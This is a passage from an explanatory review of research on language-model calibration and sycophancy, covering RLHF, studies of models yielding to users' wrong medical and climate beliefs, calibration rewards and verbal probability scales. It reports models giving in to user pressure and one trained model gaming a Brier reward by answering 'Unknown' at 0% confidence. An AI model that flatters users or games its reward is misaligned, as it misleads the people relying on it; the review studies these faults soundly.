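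A tester can separate legitimate changes from framing effects by stating the implied fact in both versions of the question. For example, both could say that the patient is 82 and frail and has never had a heart attack. One could then ask whether a statin would reduce her risk of a heart attack, and the other whether it would fail to. If the conclusions differ more often between the two versions than between repeats of the same one, her age and health can't be the reason.

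## Why does the answer change when the user states an opinion?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move its answer towards what the user appears to believe. A user might write "I'm sure statins cause memory loss" and receive a less accurate answer than someone who asks neutrally. Models seem to treat such opinions as evidence and often give them too much weight. Training on human preferences probably makes sycophancy worse.

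### How training can produce sycophancy

Training on human preferences is also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a slight preference for agreement can grow during this training. In an idealised version,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(*β* × *r*)

where *r* is the reward model's score for the answer and *β* is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a user claims that statins commonly cause memory loss, and the model would agree 20% of the time before this training. If agreeing answers all score 1 point more than corrections, agreement rises to 40% when *β* is 1 and to 65% when *β* is 2. A model that would have agreed only 1% of the time reaches just 7% when *β* is 2. The increase is therefore larger where the model was unsure to begin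 with, as it may be on many contested questions.

To test whether real reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they used the reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several new answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those questions and rarer on the others. These were public reward models, and the ones that companies use may behave differently.

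Raters may reward agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. But seeking approval can't be the whole explanation. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, exam questions along with a user's wrong answer. In one version, they told the models that the user would never see the reply and that a private grader would score it only for correctness. The models moved towards the user's answer about as much as when the user could see the reply. They moved much further when the same wrong answer came from an apparently credible source. Training on preferences could still have created the habit, since a habit learned that way can persist even when the user won't see the reply.

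### Tone, conclusion and confidence

If a user writes "I think statins are pointless at my age", a model might reply more sympathetically but describe the same benefit, which changes only the tone. It might instead call the benefit less certain, which changes its stated confidence, or agree that statins are pointless, which changes its conclusion. A change of tone doesn't harm calibration, but changes in confidence or conclusion need a reason.

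Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) found in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* that a patient's stated fears changed the tone of models' replies a lot, but changed their recommendations less often. They gave three frontier models the details of 67 patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst. Some versions added that the patient was afraid of treatment, and others that the patient was afraid of going without it. Gemini 3 Pro opened with empathy in 40% of its replies when the patient feared treatment and 85% when the patient feared going without it. In every comparison, at least 78% of the definite recommendations stayed the same.

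Claude Opus 4.6 reacted differently to fear of treatment. In ten cases it switched from recommending treatment to giving a noncommittal answer, and it never did the reverse. Some of this may be reasonable, because a patient's fear is relevant to whether an operation is worth having, although it doesn't affect how likely the aneurysm is to burst.

Stated confidence can also stay high when the conclusion changes. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, asked five commercial models to diagnose 200 dental and jaw cases. Adding an incorrect opinion attributed to a specialist cut accuracy from 58.8% to 35.5%, but average stated confidence fell only from 89.6% to 76.7%. The models were about 4 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones when no opinion was given, but there was no detectable difference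 once it was added. A reader could not then have used the models' confidence to spot the mistakes.

### The climate assessment experiment

Koneru and colleagues tested whether supplying evidence protects a model from this kind of pressure. They used 770 claims from two US National Climate Assessments, whose expert authors rate their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. They asked nineteen open-weight models to name the experts' rating. The models saw the claim alone or with up to three passages, added in order: a summary of the evidence, a list of research gaps, and the experts' explanation of their rating.

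In the neutral version the user expressed no view. In the others the user stated a belief, questioned the rating ("Are you sure?") or reported that researchers disagreed with it. In these versions the user always argued for the opposite end of the scale from the experts' rating, so if the experts' confidence was high, the user called it low. The table gives accuracy under the appeal to researchers' authority.

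| What the model saw | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 4.3% | 7.4% | 26.9% | 28.3% |
| Evidence summary added | 38.1% | 26.6% | 16.6% | 24.0% |
| Research gaps added | 35.8% | 29.2% | 11.7% | 19.4% |
| Experts' explanation added | 58.6% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 49.6% |

Mistral-7B scored 52.9% when given only the claim, so the appeal to authority eliminated nearly all of its correct answers. The same appeal lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score only from 31.8% to 28.3%, but "Are you sure?" lowered it to 14.7%. A test that used only one kind of pressure would have ranked the two models misleadingly.

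The recovery in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the experts' explanation normally states their confidence in the same standard terms that the model has to choose from. Even with that help, Mistral-7B was still wrong about 41% of the time. The original fall may also overstate sycophancy, because the user's message ended with "Please rate it accordingly" and some models may have been following that instruction.

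Larger models were not always harder to sway. When given only the claim and an appeal to authority, Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-4B scored 0%, while the smaller Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2% with or without the appeal. Answering "high" every time would score 53.9%, so the smallest model's score may have held steady only because its answers depended little on the prompt.

### Why research gaps can make a model easier to sway

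Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B each lost about 5 points when Koneru and colleagues added the research gaps. The researchers suggest that listing uncertainties without explaining how much they matter leaves a model more room to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. If the user says the evidence is limited and the next passage lists what scientists don't know, the passage seems to confirm the user's claim. But the experts had already allowed for those gaps when they rated their confidence as high, so a model that lowers the rating because of the gaps counts them twice.

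The same could happen with statins. A model might mention that there are no frail participants or decades-long trials, but not that these gaps hardly affect the evidence on heart attacks in healthy people over 70. It may then be more likely to agree with a user who calls the whole benefit unproven.

This explanation is plausible but can't account for all the results. Gemma-3-12B lost 10 points when it received the evidence summary, before it had seen any gaps, so longer prompts may be part of the problem. Separating the claims by the direction of the pressure could test the explanation. The user argued for "low" in about three-quarters of the claims, where the gaps support the user's position. In the rest, the user argued for "very high", so a list of gaps should make the model harder to sway.

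### Sceptical users and robustness "for the wrong reasons"

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, July 2026) tested whether models retreat from settled science when a user doubts it. Three small open-weight models answered questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from users who were neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon counted phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged, or presented two sides as equal.

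None of the models shifted towards false balance on climate change. Llama-3.1-8B used almost three times as many assertive phrases with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones. Qwen2.5-7B became somewhat more assertive but softened its tone, and Mistral-7B hardly changed. Phrase counts can't separate stance from style, so Cheon also had another model compare pairs of Llama's answers. It judged the answer to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That suggests some change of stance, though a judge can also mistake emphatic wording for a firmer position.

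Llama's firmer response to users who doubt climate change is not ideal either. A calibrated answer should be equally confident whatever the user believes.

The phrase "for the wrong reasons" applies mainly to Mistral. Cheon trained linear estimators, like those in Tayebi Arasteh's study, to tell from a model's activations whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The estimators were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral's position stayed stable because its activations barely reflected the user's scepticism, and calls this robustness accidental.

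This did not last when the user grew more sceptical over five turns. Mistral became more assertive and Qwen less so, while Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated facts less firmly. Robustness also varied by topic. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical, whereas its rebuttals of climate myths had become stronger.

The evidence about Mistral's activations is limited. The confidence intervals imply only about 50 test examples per model, and an attempt to change Llama's behaviour by altering its activations was inconclusive. Koneru and colleagues' results also make it hard to believe that Mistral-7B is generally insensitive to a user's doubts, since an appeal to authority reduced its accuracy to 4.3%. The tasks differed, because Cheon's users only voiced doubt while Koneru's asked for a particular rating. Whether or not this explains the different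 results, a model that keeps its answer in one test may change it in another.

### Frontier models under medical pressure

Newer commercial models resist pressure from users better, but they still give in. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* tests five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, on 200 invented cases with a clear correct treatment. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without reporting any new symptoms. In *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026), simulated patients pressed models to accept unsafe beliefs. They cited their own experience, then friends, then articles, and finally demanded agreement.

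| Test | Models | How often they gave in |
|---|---|---|
| *Persona-Driven Challenge* | Five frontier models | 7.1% of answers, from 2.4% to 15.3% by model |
| Manoranjan and colleagues, plausible wrong diagnosis | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% of conversations |
| Manoranjan and colleagues, plausible wrong diagnosis | GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.7% of conversations |
| Joy and Farhan | GPT-5.4-Mini | 21.9% of answers, and at least once in 50.3% of conversations |
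| Geduk and colleagues, specialist's opinion | Gemini 3 | 54.0% of cases |

Models agree much more often when the user persists. Across the 20 mostly open-weight models that Joy and Farhan tested, unsafe agreement rose from 5.9% of answers to the first question to 75.7% by the fifth turn. Their judge counted an answer as unsafe if it supported the patient's belief at all, even with caveats.

The rates also depend on how confident a model was in its first answer. Geduk and colleagues' models got about 41% of the cases wrong without any pressure, so they had less reason to keep their answers than models facing a clear-cut treatment decision. However, *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that ten commercial models changed their answers more readily on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous diagnoses. The format may explain this, since switching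 to another listed option is easier than constructing a new diagnosis.

Counting only the answers that match the user's belief understates how often that belief changes the answer. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the plausible wrong diagnosis in 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, so it often moved to a diagnosis the patient had not suggested. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, it adopted the disease in only 2.8% of conversations but changed its diagnosis in 24.0%. Disagreement alone seems to make the model less likely to keep its original diagnosis.

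### When a claim of expertise is evidence

Bayes' rule applies to a user's opinion as it does to a document. The model should multiply its odds by *L*, which here is how many times more likely this user would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a model gives a 3% probability to "statins commonly cause memory loss", and a user who says she is a doctor insists that they do. If *L* is 3, the probability should rise to about 8%. On an open question where the model started at 50%, the same *L* would raise the probability to 75%. An expert's opinion should therefore change a contested answer much more than a settled one.

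Even 3 may be too high for the memory claim. Doctors see older patients on statins who complain about their memory whether or not the drug is responsible, so a doctor's impression does little to show whether statins are the cause, which is what the blinded trials were designed to test.

Expertise counts for more when it gives the user information that the model lacks. A doctor may know from an examination that a patient is frail, and a cardiologist may know of a trial whose results came out after the model's training ended. In both cases the model should respond mainly to the facts, which the user can supply on request and the model can sometimes check. The model usually can't check whether the user is a doctor, which is another reason to keep *L* modest. Repeating an opinion adds no evidence, so *L* is 1 for each repetition.

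Models do not weigh expertise this carefully. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, in which users made false medical claims. When a user challenged a correct answer, the models gave in 5.1% of the time to a layperson, 5.8% to a nurse, 8.2% to a medical student and 9.0% to a physician. There is no obvious reason for a student to carry more weight than a nurse. In the test of five frontier models, medical students had the most influence of the nine kinds of user, at 19.3%, ahead of those with real authority.

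Made-up sources had opposite effects depending on when they appeared. An appeal to several fake guidelines raised the rate of giving in from 2.0% to 3.1% when it was in the user's first message, but lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7% when it challenged an answer the model had already given. Two models spent more of their written reasoning examining the user's evidence when it came as a challenge. This may explain the difference, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer.

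Models changed their answers to match the user's opinion most often on questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk. They did so 16.6% of the time on these questions, compared with 3.3% on questions about treatment. A discussion of statins involves both kinds of question, because the benefit depends on the patient's starting risk.

### Telling updating from yielding

A model updates when new information leads it to change its answer by about as much as that information justifies. It yields when the user's opinion or persistence leads it to change its answer more than the information justifies. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that testers should judge a change by the evidence available at the time, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless guess is sometimes right.

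By that standard, some of what Geduk and colleagues counted as sycophancy may have been sensible. Two specialists labelled the cases independently and agreed on 193 of the 200. A model that gets 59% right on its own would usually do better by deferring to such specialists, but every specialist's opinion in the test was wrong, so deferring could never help. The models' high confidence after changing their answers is harder to defend.

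A fair test gives the model good reasons to change its answer as well as bad ones. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopted one from a source described as reliable. For half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested answer was correct.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the reliable source's answer |
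|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would do better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone. But it also ignored most suggestions from the reliable source, including correct ones, so part of its resistance was a general tendency not to change its answers. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of the source's suggestions and most of the user's. Neither model distinguished very sharply between the source and the user.

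Giving in to users and accepting reliable corrections may depend on some of the same parameters in a model. In two small open-weight models, researchers set 1,000 parameters that supported sycophancy to zero. The models then gave in less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities stayed about the same.

*BASIL* (2025) measures how far a model overshoots by comparing the probability it states after hearing an opinion with the probability that Bayes' rule gives from its own earlier estimates. In the example of the doctor, a model that went from 3% to 40% when its own estimates implied 8% would have overshot by 32 percentage points. The method tests only whether the model is consistent with its own estimates, so a model that vastly overrates doctors' opinions could pass.

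For statins, a tester could use a model trained before the STAREE trial reported its results. The model's answer should barely change if a user merely insists that statins prevent heart attacks in healthy people over 70, but it should change substantially if the user supplies the trial's design and results. A convincing fake report would also change the answer, which counts as updating by the standard above. Protecting users from forged evidence therefore requires a way to check sources as well as resistance to pressure.

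## Can training or prompting improve calibration?

Training can make a model's probabilities much better calibrated, at least on questions similar to those in its training data. Prompting helps much less. None of the experiments below trained a model on contested treatment questions like the one about statins, so how useful these methods would be there depends on how well the gains carry over to new subjects.

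### Scoring rules as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, software gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this makes models overconfident, because the reward doesn't depend on the confidence they state.

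A developer can reward calibration by turning the Brier score into a reward:

reward = 1 − (*q* − *y*)²

where *q* is the probability the model states for a claim and *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if not. Suppose a model believes a claim to degree 70%, in the sense that claims which look like this one to the model are true 70% of the time.

| Stated probability | Reward if true | Reward if false | Average reward |
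|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The average reward is 0.79 − (*q* − 0.7)², so the model earns the most by stating 70%. This depends on squaring the distance between *q* and *y*. If the penalty were the plain distance, stating 70% would earn 0.58 on average and stating 100% would earn 0.70, so training would push the model towards false certainty.

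Developers who know the correct label for every claim can also use such a rule without reinforcement learning, by adjusting the model directly to improve its score. *Narrow Decision Models* notes that this reaches the same optimum with less random noise.

### When the model also chooses the answer

The Brier reward works well for a fixed claim. But if a model writes its own answer and then states how likely that answer is to be right, it can get a perfect Brier score by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with this reward, it answered 0.03% of easy maths questions correctly, compared with 95.4% under the ordinary reward (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*).

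Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solved this by adding a point for a correct answer:

reward = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model states exactly that, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². An answer that is 70% likely to be right earns 0.49, one that is 40% likely earns 0.16, and a deliberately wrong one earns nothing. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

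Doubling the Brier penalty changes the average reward to *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%. On these hard questions, a wrong answer given with 0% confidence then scores higher on average, because it earns zero. When Tan and colleagues doubled the penalty on questions with some of the source documents missing, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones.

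Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several documents. They tested it on similar questions and on six sets of other kinds of questions, such as trivia and maths.

| Method | Calibration error, similar questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53 points | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37 points | 46 points |
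| The same, with a prompt to analyse uncertainty | 34 points | 39 points |
| The same, with confidence read from activations | 10 points | 38 points |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 7 points | 24 points |
| Calibration reward | 3 points | 21 points |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%) and improved calibration far more than the prompt did. But an error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large, and a medical controversy is likely to be unfamiliar in the same way.

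*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, October 2026), a successor, narrows the gap a little. The model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward penalises a difference between the two confidence levels when the answer is right, and penalises confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on maths had a calibration error of 17 points on other subjects, compared with 22 for Damani's method, and was slightly more accurate.

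Lee and Lee attribute the improvement to the attention to reasoning, but their reward also favours caution. With both penalties at full weight, a model that is 70% likely to be right earns the most by stating about 58% confidence, so the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. Understatement alone could reduce calibration error on unfamiliar subjects, because models are usually overconfident there.

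### Weighing evidence piece by piece

These experiments measured a model's confidence in its own answers. EDB-Bio, a test that *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* introduced in October 2026, is closer to the problem of contested questions because the model has to weigh research findings. It contains 96,000 biological hypotheses of three kinds:

- a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell
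- a type of cancer cell needs a particular gene to grow
- a genetic variant raises or lowers a human trait

A study has already tested each hypothesis, but the model isn't given the result. It is given up to 16 other findings, some closely related and some irrelevant, and outputs the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis. One hypothesis was that the skin-cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a certain gene in stomach-cancer cells. The model was given one finding that the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung-cancer cells and another that the drug raised it by a similar amount in skin-cancer cells. The hidden result supported the hypothesis.

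The researchers made half of the hypotheses true, so a forecaster who always states 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. They also trained an open-weight model, Qwen3, on this task and called the trained versions Ibis0. The table covers 6,000 hypotheses kept out of training and reports a smoothed version of calibration error that doesn't require grouping the forecasts.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
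|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 points | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 26 points | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 24 points | 0.75 |
| Qwen3, untrained, no reasoning | 0.334 | 31 points | 0.66 |
| Ibis0, stating a probability in text | 0.193 | 3 points | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, with a numerical output | 0.177 | 7 points | 0.82 |

Both frontier models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but neither scored better than it would have by answering 50% every time. The researchers call the models underconfident, meaning that their probabilities were too low on average for a set in which half the hypotheses are true, not that they stayed too close to 50%. A model that gives 10% to hypotheses of which 35% are true is underconfident in this sense, even though it is too sure that they are false.

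Part of this may come from the design of the test. The test set was artificially balanced, but only about 9% of the drug measurements and 10% of the gene-growth measurements in the underlying data are positive, so the models may have started from realistic base rates that were wrong for the test. The catalogue of genetic variants records mostly positive findings, and Opus 5's calibration error there was only 8 points, compared with 33 and 31 for the other two kinds. However, a prompt to start from 50% improved calibration only modestly and worsened discrimination, so the base rate is probably not the whole explanation.

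Ibis0 learned from 32,000 examples of each kind of hypothesis, while the frontier models had none, so its lead doesn't show that it is better at judging science in general. Some hidden results in the genetics test had also appeared as evidence during training, but excluding those cases barely changed the scores. Reasoning in text before answering gave Ibis0 no advantage (a Brier score of 0.207).

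### Rescaling after the fact

A cheaper remedy leaves the model alone and corrects its numbers. Platt scaling, a standard method, does this with two constants:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. If *a* is 1 and *b* triples the odds, a stated 10% becomes 25% and a stated 25% becomes 50%. The researchers chose the constants on half of the test hypotheses of each kind and applied them to the other half, then swapped the halves. Rescaling improved GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score from 0.288 to 0.206 and Opus 5's from 0.277 to 0.200, and left calibration errors of only 2 and 3 points. Discrimination hardly changed, because rescaling keeps the claims in the same order.

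The frontier models therefore fell short on this test mostly because their numbers were on the wrong scale. They resembled Carla in the first section, whose numbers became useful once someone had checked her record. After the same correction, Ibis0 with a numerical output still did better, scoring 0.171, because it ranked the hypotheses better.

Rescaling requires labelled claims of the same kind, and it can make calibration worse. When Abbasli and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-4o's confidence on trivia questions, the calibration error rose from 9 points to 23. On questions about common misconceptions, a simpler method with one constant reduced the error from 28 points to 12.

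### Overreaction to single results

The researchers also revealed the findings one at a time for 768 hypotheses, to check whether the models changed their probabilities by the right amount. Every model overreacted on average. When untrained Qwen3 multiplied its odds by 10 after a finding, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.3. When Ibis0 did the same while stating its probabilities in text, the justified factor was about 8, so its changes were close to the right size. The frontier models fell between the two.

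Some of the measured overreaction is noise, because a model that draws its answer at random can state a different probability even when the evidence has not changed. Noise can't explain the result for Ibis0 with a numerical output, which involves no random draw. It had the best Brier score, but when its odds changed tenfold, a change of only about 2.6-fold was justified. So a model can forecast well from a whole body of evidence and still overreact to one new finding. On statins, a model with this fault might move too far towards "stopping is safe" after reading SAGA/SITE alone.

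In another check, the researchers paired a supporting finding with an invented version that pointed the other way just as strongly. The effect of the pair should equal the two separate effects combined. For untrained Qwen3, the odds were off by a factor of almost 6. Training with the Brier reward cut the factor to about 1.2, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better without such training.

Calibrated probabilities also helped to choose which experiment to look at next. One procedure used Ibis0's probabilities to calculate which result would reduce uncertainty the most. Its first choice yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the first choice of the best frontier model, which was prompted to choose. Ibis0 had no such advantage when it was prompted in the same way.

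### Would this work for medical controversies?

The researchers trained the numerical-output version on two kinds of hypothesis and tested it on the third to see whether the gains carried over.

| Kind left out of training | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained on the other two | Calibration gain kept | Discrimination gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and gene activity | 0.363 | 0.254 | 86% | 10% |
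| Genes needed for growth | 0.286 | 0.234 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants and traits | 0.351 | 0.299 | 58% | −7% |

The percentages compare these gains with those from training on all three kinds. The model had learned a sensible range of probabilities, so most of the improvement in calibration carried over to a field it had not seen. Almost none of the improvement in discrimination did, meaning the model was little better at telling true hypotheses from false ones there. It beat a constant answer of 50% in only one of the three cases.

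Even the transfer of calibration may not extend to medicine. Half of the hypotheses were true in all three fields, and *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* acknowledges that this may explain why calibration transferred between them. Suppose a model learns to state 70% in a field where half of all claims are true. In a field where only 20% are true, evidence of the same strength would support a probability of about 37%. A developer can't simply correct for this, because nobody knows what share of contested medical claims are true.

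The other obstacle is getting enough labels. EDB-Bio could draw on huge databases of laboratory and genetic results, while a large trial such as STAREE takes years to settle a few claims. A few hundred settled treatment claims might be enough for Platt scaling, which has only two constants to estimate, but teaching a model to tell good medical evidence from bad would probably take far more. EDB-Bio also presents each finding as a tidy summary in a fixed format, whereas someone judging a trial report has to notice problems such as missing data.

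The most plausible use of these methods in medicine is therefore to rescale the probabilities of a model that already ranks treatment claims well. A developer could fit the correction on older trials and test it on newer ones. The correction would still apply mainly to treatments that seemed promising enough to test.

### Training confidence to follow the evidence

Doctors often have to judge a case before all the test results are in. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* trained models to estimate how likely they were to answer correctly from the information available. The researchers showed a model different parts of each clinical case, such as the history with or without a scan. For each version, they had the model answer ten times and trained its confidence to match the share of answers that were correct.

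In one case, a newborn with vomiting and a swollen abdomen had Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Given the history and an X-ray, the model was right 4 times out of 10. Its confidence was 99% before this training and 51% after it. When the researchers added a biopsy result that confirmed the disease, the model was right every time and the trained model's confidence rose to 97%.

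Across four models and three sets of questions, training lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the models' confidence before training, and by 5% to 28% compared with Platt scaling. Unlike Platt scaling, it also improved discrimination. But the two clinical tests had only 60 and 63 cases, and every case had a known diagnosis.

A similar method might work for treatments. Researchers could give a model Gartlehner and colleagues' snapshots, which contain only the earliest trials on a question, and use the estimate from all the trials as the label. The model would then learn how often early findings hold up. This would prepare it for contested questions better than training on exam questions does, but no one has tested it.

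### Activations, separate claims and averages

Reading confidence from a model's activations takes little compute once someone has trained the estimator, but the evidence for it is weak. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the estimator was off by 10 points on questions similar to its training questions and by 38 on others. Its discrimination was only 0.55 and 0.53, so it had mostly learned the average success rate. The evidence-grade estimator for clinical claims, which mostly picked up wording, also did worse on new material.

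Scoring an answer claim by claim helps readers see which sentence to doubt, but it doesn't reliably improve calibration. On trivia questions, Abbasli and colleagues' method reduced the calibration error of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 31 points to 13, but raised that of another, Llama-3.1-8B, from 5 to 20. On questions about misconceptions, the method did badly with GPT-4o, while cross-examining the model gave an error of only 11 points. Claim-by-claim scoring seems most useful for choosing which claims to check against retrieved evidence.

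Sampling several answers reduces random variation. Damani and colleagues had their trained model analyse the same answer repeatedly and averaged the confidences, but this improved the Brier score only modestly because the confidences were already similar. Sampling improved accuracy more. When the model answered each question several times, a vote weighted by the model's confidence in each answer picked the right one more often than a simple majority vote did.

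A tester can also average the answers to two opposite wordings. In the earlier example about statins and heart attacks, the two answers implied 80% and 60% for the same claim, and their average is 70%. The squared error of this average is always lower than the average squared error of the two answers, by

(difference between the two probabilities)² / 4

which here is 0.2² / 4 = 0.01. The gain is certain but usually small. In the framing experiment, opposite wordings added only about 4 disagreements per 100 pairs, so much of the benefit would come from asking twice. Averaging both orders of a set of documents works the same way and could help more, because order sometimes reversed an answer completely. A model that gives 99% in one order and 1% in the other would end up at 50%, which correctly signals that its answer is unreliable.

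### Inheriting the experts' errors

The main risk of training on expert grades is that the model learns the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge. Suppose experts endorse 80% of the claims in some category, but only 60% of the claims in that category are true. A proper scoring rule then rewards the model for stating 80% confidence, and the model would appear perfectly calibrated on a test that uses the same experts' labels. Tan and colleagues similarly warn that errors in marking answers can affect a model's confidence.

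Random labelling mistakes do less damage than shared ones, because they only pull the model's confidence towards 50%, and a developer who knows the error rate can correct for that. When a whole profession trusts a treatment that doesn't work, the labels are all wrong in the same direction, and a developer can't detect the problem from the labels alone. Medicine has many such cases, including the overturned practices in Tayebi Arasteh's collection.

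The best reply is to train on outcomes wherever they exist and use expert grades only for the rest. The EDB-Bio researchers took their labels from experiments. They used biologists' ranking of the evidence to choose which findings the models saw, but did not train the models to match it. On genetic hypotheses, every model gave more weight than the biologists did to findings about the same variant and a different trait. The researchers accept that either the models or the ranking could be wrong. Training the models to copy the ranking would have removed the disagreement without showing which was wrong.

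Defenders of expert grades can also point out that a model without this training has already absorbed experts' errors from textbooks and articles, along with the errors of people who know much less. Grades at least come with dates and reasons, so a developer can replace one when a new trial overturns it. Djulbegovic and colleagues found that grades at the top of the scale are fairly reliable. The risk of error is greater for low-certainty claims, which include many contested ones.

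A developer could measure how much of the experts' error a model has learned by training it only on their grades from before a certain year, then comparing its confidence in practices that later trials overturned with its confidence in those they did not overturn. Lower confidence in the overturned practices would mean that the model had learned something about evidence that the grades did not contain, while equal confidence in both would mean that it had only learned to repeat the experts.

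## How should a model word its uncertainty?

A model should use numbers for the size of an effect and plain words for its confidence in each claim. It should put a number next to any word that readers are likely to misread. Experiments on readers support some, but not all, of this advice.

The claim that atorvastatin prevents strokes in healthy people over 70 shows the options. In STAREE the hazard ratio for stroke was 0.87, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.11. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate is 1.1 standard errors on the side of benefit. Someone who started with no view and used only this trial should therefore think it about 87% likely that the drug lowers the stroke rate at all. (The match with 0.87 is a coincidence.)

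| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Single number | There is about an 87% chance that atorvastatin lowers the stroke rate. |
| Range | The effect on strokes is probably somewhere between a 32% reduction and an 11% increase. |
| Fixed verbal scale | Atorvastatin probably reduces strokes (with a published definition of "probably"). |
| Free wording | Atorvastatin seems to prevent some strokes, but the trial had too few of them to be sure. |

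A tester can score the single number directly, but it may look more exact than the evidence allows. The range shows that harm is possible, but it doesn't show that values near the middle are more likely than those at the ends. A fixed scale reads naturally but works only if readers know the definitions. Only free wording lets a model explain why a claim is uncertain, but readers have to guess how uncertain the claim is.

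### Fixed verbal scales

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. As he recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the phrase.

US intelligence agencies now define probability words such as "likely" in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has its own definitions.

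| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain, or almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely, or almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

A probability of 87% is "likely" on the IPCC's scale and "very likely" on the intelligence scale. A language model has learned from text that uses both scales and much more text that uses neither, so "likely" has no fixed meaning in its answers unless its developer defines it.

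Both organisations also rate confidence separately from probability. The IPCC bases confidence on the quality, amount and consistency of the evidence. The intelligence directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them. A fair coin landing heads and an unstudied drug working might both get a probability of 50%, but more research could change only the drug's probability.

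GRADE uses standard sentences rather than percentages. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso et al., 2020) sets out these sentences, each of which combines the certainty of the evidence with the size of the effect.

| Certainty | Standard wording |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment reduces the outcome |
| Moderate | The treatment probably reduces the outcome |
| Low | The treatment may reduce the outcome |
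| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect |

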